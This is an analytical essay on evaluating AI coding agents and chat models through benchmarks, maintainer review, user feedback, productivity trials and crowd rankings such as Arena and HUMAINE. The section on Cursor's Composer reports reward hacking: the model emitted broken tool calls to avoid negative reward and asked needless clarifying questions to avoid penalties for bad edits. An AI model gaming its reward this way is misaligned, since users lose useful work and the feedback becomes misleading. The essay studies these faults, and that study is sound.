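SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch, or set of changes. The benchmark then checks that tests that failed before the original developer's fix now pass, and that tests that already passed still do.

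In a real project, the patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides what goes into the shared code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted at the time, and accepted only 68 per cent. To allow for their strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent counted as 50.

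Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long. Others broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. GPT-5's patches had considerably worse code quality than those of Anthropic's models.

Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The study is therefore good evidence that a benchmark score overstates how much of the work is ready to use, but it doesn't show that models can't do better.

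Newer benchmarks are meant to cover more of what maintainers care about. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test that grades code quality and gives the agent only a short description from which to infer what the maintainer wants. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, created CursorBench from its users' sessions. One task is an error message followed by the word "fix". According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, the company created the benchmark because public scores no longer matched how developers received new models.

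Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first in Cursor's CursorBench 4.0, with 57.8 per cent at a listed cost of $13.43. A cheaper setting of the same model scores 56.0 per cent at $3.97, and many developers would presumably prefer it, but offline scores can't show whether they do. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a process that combines offline scores with live evidence. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that the live experiments are meant to catch differences between automatic scores and developers' satisfaction.

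### Training on what programmers keep

Cursor also makes its own model, Composer, and trains it partly on users' reactions. Developers usually train coding models in simulated programming environments, but simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person directing the work, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Cursor therefore uses real sessions for some of the training.

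Cursor's training cycle for Composer takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and uses those rewards to train the model. It then runs the new version on its offline evaluations, including CursorBench, to check that it isn't significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and users' reactions to it provide the rewards for the next cycle.

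Because the cycle is short, the rewards nearly always reflect the behaviour of the model being trained. Meta's reward models, by contrast, fell to chance accuracy within weeks as conversations and models changed. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older model's data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

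In an A/B test, they found these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time spent waiting) | −10.3% |

The first two measures are implicit feedback, so they cover people who would never click a rating. A kept edit is also closer to the product's purpose than a heart on a chat message. But a programmer may keep an edit without reading it, or delete one that was useful as a first draft.

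Cursor published no baselines or confidence intervals for these figures. If they are relative changes, and 100 of every 1,000 requests had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 97 would do so with the new version. Some of the improvement may have come from faster responses, since people who wait less are likely to complain less. If the rewards were based on the same two measures, the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's test in April 2025, because the model was trained to improve the measures used to judge it.

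### Two ways to avoid a penalty

The first fault that Jackson and colleagues describe involved *tool calls*, the requests Composer writes to read a file or run a command. Another program can carry out these requests only if they follow a fixed format. When Composer wrote an invalid call, Cursor originally discarded the example from the training data.

On tasks that were too hard for Composer, ordinary attempts usually failed and received a negative reward, so training made them less likely. Broken calls received no reward at all, so training didn't make them less likely, and they could take over some of the probability that ordinary attempts had lost. Composer ended up producing broken calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Training can produce this behavior without any plan on the model's part, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick.

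Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as negative examples. The post doesn't say how the company discovered the fault. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that for Composer 2.5, when the model made an incorrect call, Cursor also showed it a better one and trained it on the correct result.

The second fault was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a response with no edit avoided any penalty for bad code. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a clarifying question earns 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of being good then has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question scores better.

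Asking a clarifying question is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward also favoured asking when the request was clear and the work was difficult. It never went back to favouring edits, however rarely Composer made them, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but didn't publish the new formula. Meta's thumbs-up predictors, by contrast, scored clarifying questions too low.

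The share of edits that users keep might not have revealed this problem. Suppose an agent edits code in response to 100 requests and users keep 60 of the edits. A later version asks questions instead of editing on the 30 riskiest requests, where users would have kept only 10 edits. It makes 70 edits, and users keep 50. The share kept rises from 60 to 71 per cent, but users keep ten fewer edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also easier to catch, because real users object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it "by definition, leads to a better model". This is true, but a particular reward may not capture what users want. Composer's reward failed to do so on two occasions, and in those respects the model became less useful as its reward increased.

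Their practical claim, that real users help expose cheating, is stronger. A simulated environment gives a higher score to a model that cheats, while annoyed users can alert the company to the fault. This depends on users noticing the fault quickly, since Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A needless question is obvious at once, but a security hole may stay hidden for months, and the edit that introduced it counts as a success in the meantime.

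Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer before returning to the user. This would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result. That should help identify features that are missing or don't work, but a user can approve a result and later find a serious fault in it.

### Star ratings for software agents

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) reports A/B tests on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that people used for their own work. Each new conversation received one version of the agent at random. Whenever the agent finished a stretch of work, the interface invited the user to rate its performance from one to five stars.

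The study covered more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users, but only about 5 per cent of sessions had a rating. The 1,747 rated sessions averaged 4.07 stars. To make use of the others, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the rating from 15 features of a session, such as the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent *pushed* code, meaning that it sent its changes to the project's shared copy. They then estimated average satisfaction with each version as

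$$\hat{\mu}=\bar{Y}_{\text{rated}}+\lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}}-\bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

Here Ȳ is the average of the actual ratings, f̄ is the average predicted rating in each group, and λ is the weight given to the predictions. Suppose rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the predictor gives an average of 4.0 for them and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0), or 4.0 stars. If every prediction were half a star too high, the estimate would be the same, because the error would be in both predicted averages and cancel out.

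The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. They were similar in most of the 15 features, but people who left ratings had sent noticeably more messages.

Users rated agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 higher than those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 5.86 per cent. In a separate test, GPT-5 scored 7.83 per cent lower than Claude Sonnet 4, or about a third of a star if this is a percentage of the average rating. The paper's appendix gives the gap as 6.9 per cent, or 7.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 13.6) using actual ratings alone, so GPT-5's lower rating doesn't depend on predicted ratings.

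Two other findings were statistically significant only when the predicted ratings were included: the advantage of Claude Sonnet 4 over its predecessor, and a gain of 3.1 per cent from showing users the agent's plan. The predictor was weak, with a correlation of 0.29 between predicted and actual ratings. LLM judges that read the whole session did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23, and tended to predict lower ratings than users gave.

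With a correlation of 0.29, the formula should narrow a confidence interval by only about 4 per cent. Chen and colleagues report an average reduction of 39.5 per cent, which would need a correlation of about 0.8. The combined estimates may have used more of the ratings, or the predictor may have seen some of these ratings in training and so looked more accurate than it was. If the predictor had seen them, the intervals are too narrow and the two findings are less certain than they appear.

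Chen and colleagues also looked for reasons users liked GPT-5 less. Its rated sessions had 32 per cent fewer user messages (29 per cent by the averages in the appendix), and the agent pushed code in 45 per cent of them, compared with 61 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that users gave up earlier, but people also send fewer messages when an agent finishes sooner, and the message count alone can't show which happened. A language model checked users' messages for signs of trouble. It flagged GPT-5 for misunderstanding the request in 18 per cent of sessions and leaving work unfinished in 35 per cent, compared with 28 and 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Users have fewer chances to complain in shorter conversations, so these lower rates don't prove that GPT-5 made fewer mistakes.

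### Benchmarks against ratings

Chen and colleagues then compared the ratings with seven benchmarks that test similar work. The table gives GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4, in per cent, which is negative where GPT-5 did worse. Continuous integration is the set of automatic checks that run when someone changes a project's shared code.

| Type of task | Lead on the benchmark | Lead in users' ratings |
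|---|---|---|
| Fixing continuous integration | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Testing code | 21.8 | 4.0 |
| Writing code from scratch | 19.0 | −17.9 |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | 15.8 | −6.1 |
| Research | 14.6 | −7.8 |
| Fixing problems in a codebase | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8 | −4.6 |

GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it lower on four of the seven types of task. For the earlier pair of models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, bigger benchmark gains tended to go with bigger rating gains, with a correlation of 0.66.

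The paper reports a weak negative correlation for GPT-5, giving it as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. But the figures in the table have a correlation of about +0.3, or −0.35 without the first row. Seven pairs of numbers are too few to show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

The individual rows are also uncertain, because some are based on as few as 35 ratings. The overall comparison of the two models, with 150 ratings per model, had a margin of error of about six points either way, and with 35 per model the margin would be about 13 points. Given that margin, only two of the differences in ratings are clearly more than chance, and one of them, continuous integration, agrees with the benchmark.

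Benchmark scores and developers' ratings therefore differ most clearly for code written from scratch. This may be because people starting a new program often change the specification after seeing the first attempt, whereas a benchmark can specify exactly what the finished program should do. The poor code quality that METR's maintainers found in GPT-5's patches may also have lowered its ratings, but no experiment has tested either explanation.

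Across the rated sessions, the correlation between stars and pushing code was only 0.117, so a high rating is weak evidence that the user kept the code. A user may be delighted with an agent's explanation of a bug without changing a line, or may push a poor fix because a deadline is close.

### Feeling faster

Programmers also use assistants to save time, but they can badly misjudge how much they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Most had used chatbots before, but fewer than half had used Cursor, the main tool in the trial. They used it mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

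The developers listed real tasks from their projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they listed the tasks first, the result could not be inflated by developers taking on more small, easy jobs when they had AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40 per cent.

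Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought the size of the projects and the developers' expertise had made AI less useful, and warned that people working on small or unfamiliar projects might well be faster with it. Some participants said AI made the work less tiring. A developer could reasonably like a tool for that reason even if it saved no time, but these developers also believed it had saved them time.

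The models in that trial are long out of date, and METR's follow-up does not support the conclusion that AI slows developers down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include no change.

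METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged participation too.

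The same problem may have affected the first trial to a smaller degree. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted some important or daunting tasks because he might have had to do them without AI. For the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, compared with 6 per cent overall in METR's data. Its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, so 20 per cent is more a plausible upper figure than a best guess.

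Working time had also become hard to measure, since people did other things while an agent worked. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks chosen by the researchers, and designs in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers' reluctance to give up AI shows that they value it, but the first trial is a reason not to treat their reluctance as a measure of time saved.

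### Time saved and value gained

A correct estimate of time saved can still exaggerate what a programmer has gained, because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code), each taking an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer starts writing eight a day along with the four documents.

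The work the engineer did in a day before AI would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33 per cent. The work the engineer now does in an eight-hour day would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 per cent. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, the true gain is 41 per cent. If AI instead cuts the time for pull requests from five hours each to one, the gain is 67 per cent measured on the old work and 200 per cent on the new, and the true gain is 124 per cent. Time saved on the new work exaggerates the benefit because the engineer would not have done some of that work if it had still taken as long as it did before AI.

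Self-reported gains fit this pattern. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was asked. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. Only two had public work it could check, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains.

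Across whole companies, more code has not clearly led to more finished software. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, who analysed work records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code increased by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent, but the rate at which teams completed tasks and larger product features did not change significantly.

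Much of the extra effort went into review. The average time to review and accept a pull request rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, and the share that needed changes nearly doubled. This was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at the companies may have affected the results. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without releasing as much new software. A programmer can correctly report saving an hour on code that takes a colleague an extra hour to review.

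The four measures therefore answer different questions about the same piece of work:

| Measure | What it captures | How it can improve without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Whether the code does what the tests check | The code passes but is too poor for a maintainer to accept |
| Edits kept | Whether the programmer left the code in place while someone was measuring | The agent avoids difficult edits, or nobody reads the ones it makes |
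| Star ratings | How the people who chose to rate a session felt about it | Unhappy users stop leaving ratings |
| Time saved | How long a given task takes with and without AI | The task wasn't worth doing, or the work moves to reviewers |

A programmer's own estimate of time saved is an opinion about the experience, like a star rating. Measuring the time actually saved requires a comparison with similar work done without the assistant, and programmers are increasingly unwilling to work without it.

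## Crowd comparisons: Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor tested models on their own users and decided which results to publish. Outsiders can't run such tests, but they can ask the public to compare rival companies' models. The best-known site for this opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, runs a more controlled study called HUMAINE.

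### From a prompt to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, then learns which models wrote them. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This method gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and can rank two models that were never compared directly.

The scores use a scale borrowed from chess. Leaving ties aside, a model with a lead of d points wins a vote with probability

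$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead would win 64 per cent of votes, but the differences near the top are much smaller. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the general ranking for mid-November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, another Gemini 4 model came second with 1,522, and the model in 28th place had 1,482. By the formula, the leader would win 51 per cent of votes against the runner-up and 56 per cent against the model in 28th place. The leader's score had a margin of error of 10 points either way, so first place was uncertain.

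In January 2026 LMArena (2026) claimed 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, who used it for tasks including coding, legal and medical questions, web search and creative work. By August the text ranking rested on more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. That many votes make the sampling error small, but they don't make the voters representative of other people. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Some of them presumably need the answer, while others are testing new models with riddles.

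Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers whose models it ranks, including OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024 the site's operators, then a research group called LMSYS, tried to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called *style control*, which adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

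$$P(A \text{ wins})=\sigma\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and β is each model's strength. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths, then rescaled. A 20-token difference therefore has a large effect on z when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, and almost none when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates the γ coefficients and the model strengths together from the votes, so a model that wins by writing longer answers gets less credit for those wins.

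The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28 per cent higher odds of winning. That equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, nearly the gap between first and 28th place in November 2026. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because long answers contain more of them.

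With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis can't completely separate length from quality. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so the correction may remove credit for the better quality. Randomly assigning longer and shorter versions of the same answer would be a better test, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

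Arena was still publishing style-controlled text scores in 2026, when andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a new model was missing from the dataset. But style control corrects only for features that someone has thought to count, so it wouldn't correct for charm.

### The Llama 4 entry

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and one of its models, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they didn't find Maverick better than models ranked below it. The version on Arena turned out to be a special one that Meta had "optimized for conversationality".

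In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests and promised to change their rules. They also added the publicly downloadable version. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that this version did much worse.

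The voters had probably expressed their preferences accurately. The ranking misled people because it was for a model they couldn't use, and because Meta had optimised that model for the preference Arena measures.

### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's problems went well beyond one entry. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They analysed records of about 2 million contests and found 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena under anonymous names in the run-up to Llama 4. A company could test many variants privately and publish the score of only one.

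If a company enters several copies of the same model, chance will give each a slightly different score, so the highest score will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues tried this with two copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models had scores between those two.

Arena correctly replied that the two scores did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a company that chooses which score to publish can benefit from chance differences like this one.

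They also disagreed about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation: about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

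A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of error of 10 points from about 4,300 votes. With 3,000 votes, the margin would be about 12 points, which is a standard error of 6. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. That is far below 100 points, but it would have moved a model from 10th place to about 3rd in November 2026.

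More votes don't remove the advantage when the variants differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two release candidates of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Arena considers this kind of testing useful because it helps companies find their best model, but that holds only if Arena's voters want what the company's users want. The company is in effect doing best-of-n sampling over whole models, with the crowd as the reward model. If voters and users want different things, the winner may be the variant that best exploits weaknesses in the crowd's judgment.

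Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's and Google's models had received 20.4 and 19.2 per cent of all Arena data, respectively. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks.

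Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so this was not a gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its scores have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. A correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's data. Meta's predictor of heart reactions likewise showed no sign beforehand that it would encourage farewells. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn the style of Arena's prompts, but weaker evidence that it would rise in the public ranking.

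One disagreement, over open models' share, was mostly about the definition of "open". Arena disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent and gave 40.9 per cent instead. The paper lists 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for models with only their weights open. The total, 38.6 per cent, is close to Arena's figure.

### Arena in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena's rules dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, include neither measure. A company may still test several unreleased variants anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a model before its test is complete.

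Other rules have become stricter. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. A company that wants a ranking shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it retires; Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that disappeared without notice to their developers. But a company may still choose the system prompt its model uses on Arena, so the model's style may be different elsewhere.

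Arena has also changed how it collects votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into side-by-side comparisons in March 2026, and has counted those votes since May. These votes involve longer and harder prompts, but they also have new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both with extra terms in the regression, as it does for style.

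Arena has also started to measure things other than preference. According to Mehr News, in 2026 it added a factuality score based on extracting checkable claims from answers and verifying them. In June it launched a ranking of agents based on behaviour, such as whether users download an agent's files or express disapproval. An index added in October counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

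These measures are also proxies, and Arena has already had to repair two of them. Its "steerability" score originally recorded only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that got things right the first time earned no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to pass. Arena changed this score in September and the score for recovering from failed commands, which had the same flaw, in October.

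### A recruited panel

HUMAINE addresses a different weakness of Arena, its self-selected voters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They set targets for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and paid participants £9 an hour. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and would benefit if developers decided they needed recruited panels. The researchers released their data, so others can check the analysis.

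Each participant chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns. The median conversation had six. A language model watched for people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and the researchers removed fewer than 1.6 per cent of participants after three warnings. Participants then chose a winner or a tie on each of five questions:

- core task performance and reasoning
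- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

Petrova and colleagues sent every message the participant typed to both models, because two separate conversations might have gone in different directions and made the comparison unfair. But this means participants can't tailor a follow-up to each model. If one model asks about the participant's budget and the participant replies "about £500", the other model gets the same reply without having asked. The design therefore can't fully test how well a model gathers information before it answers, which is the behaviour that Meta's reaction predictors undervalued.

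Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 models. At the time, it was only 13th on HELM, a collection of automatic benchmarks. Many of the models lower down in HUMAINE were too close to rank with confidence.

### Counting ties

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. Petrova and colleagues used an extension named after the statistician Roger Davidson, which gives the three possible results these probabilities:

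$$p_A=\frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}\qquad p_{\text{tie}}=\frac{\nu}{Z}\qquad p_B=\frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}\qquad Z=e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu$$

The advantage of A over B is η, and ν measures how readily people declare a tie on a given question. Two equally good models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). Ties are most likely when η is zero and become rarer as the gap between the models grows, so a tie is evidence that the models are close.

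For an illustration, let A have the same advantage, η = 0.5, on two questions. Equal models would tie 10 per cent of the time on one question and 65 per cent on the other:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.22 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| ν = 3.71 | 28% | 62% | 10% |

In both rows, A beats B about 2.7 times as often as it loses, so the model estimates the same advantage from either. But 1,000 comparisons produce about 910 decisions in one row and 380 in the other, so the estimate from the row with fewer decisions is less precise.

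Comparisons ended in a tie 65 per cent of the time for trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 per cent of the time for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that an open-ended chat seldom tests safety. People may also have been unable to tell which model was more trustworthy. Someone who asks about a medicine and gets two plausible answers can't compare their reliability without checking them, but can easily say which was more pleasant to read. The 65 per cent tie rate is therefore not evidence that the models are equally trustworthy.

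### Age and the mix of the sample

Petrova and colleagues estimated an overall strength θ for each model, plus an adjustment u for each age, ethnic and political group. They fitted all the groups together, which pulls a group's adjustment towards zero unless its votes give clear evidence of a difference. They then weighted the adjustments by each group's share w of the population in the census:

$$\theta_{\text{pop}}=\theta+\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum w\,u_{\text{age}}+\sum w\,u_{\text{ethnicity}}+\sum w\,u_{\text{politics}}\right)$$

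The factor of 1/√3 keeps three sets of adjustments on the same scale as one.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Three models have the following strengths among people under 55 and people of 55 or over:

| | Under 55 | 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model C | −0.7 | 0.3 |

The younger group ranks them A, B, C and the older group C, B, A. If the overall score is the average of the two groups weighted by their size, the winner depends on who takes part:

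| Share under 55 | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.18 | −0.50 | A |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.30 | B |
| 10% | −0.31 | 0.11 | 0.20 | C |

If 80 per cent of a website's visitors were under 55, model A would win its vote. If the census showed that only 60 per cent of the population was under 55, weighting the same votes to match would make B the winner, although neither age group likes B best. A company with one default model might reasonably choose B, but one that could offer two would do better with A and C.

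In the real data, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. Some of these differences are noise, because each group supplied only part of the votes and many models were nearly tied. But noise should have affected the ethnic and political groups about as much, so it doesn't explain why the differences were roughly twice as large for age.

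Older people also declared ties slightly more often on the overall question, at 12.5 per cent compared with 9.7 per cent for the youngest group. On task performance, the rates were 39 per cent for older people and 32 per cent for the youngest group.

These differences between groups barely help predict an individual's vote. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 update covering 51 models, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 per cent of how people judge. However, a slight preference shared by thousands of people can still reorder models that are nearly tied.

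Weighting adjusts each group's share of the sample, but the people who join may still differ from the rest of their group. A 70-year-old who takes part in paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than most people of that age. The census weights also treat age, ethnicity and politics separately, so they wouldn't account for a preference found only among, say, young conservatives.

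### Mistakes in a confident tone

A representative panel can still overlook errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked one group of crowd workers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less.

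They then tested whether tone affects people's ability to notice errors. A hidden instruction told each model to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowd's rate of factual errors found was lower than the researchers' by 16 percentage points when models had no instruction about tone, 22 points for assertive answers, and 5 points for cautious ones.

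Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't solve the problem, because tone biases that judgement too. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although that may be because better answers warrant more assertiveness. The researchers knew the experiment's purpose when they did their own checking, so their marks weren't fully independent. The models, which included Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, were also much weaker than current ones.

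Prolific's 2026 data allow a later test with newer models and a broader public. An LLM judge scored each conversation for how well the model's confidence matched its grounds. An answer one standard deviation better on this measure had 9 per cent *lower* odds of winning, after allowing for the overall strength of the two models. The effect is small and relies on a language model's assessment of calibration, but it is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that people tend to reward unfounded confidence.

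The raters may also have formed one general impression and applied it to all five HUMAINE ratings. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in those ratings, so asking five questions yields much less than five times as much information as asking one.

### What a reward model would learn from the votes

Developers train reward models on the same kind of comparison, so a crowd study can show what such a model would learn before anyone optimises against it. Prolific used LLM judges to score both sides of 49,383 decisive contests. The table gives the change in a side's odds of winning when it is one standard deviation higher on each feature:

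| Feature | All votes pooled | Allowing for the models' overall strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | +49% | +28% |
| Sycophancy | +33% | +12% |
| Length | −6% | −4% |

People mainly rewarded answers that completed the task. They didn't reward length, whereas in LMSYS's 2024 data a comparable advantage in length raised the odds of winning by 28 per cent. The later models, the longer conversations and the paid panel could each explain the difference, so a style correction estimated on one crowd may be wrong for another.

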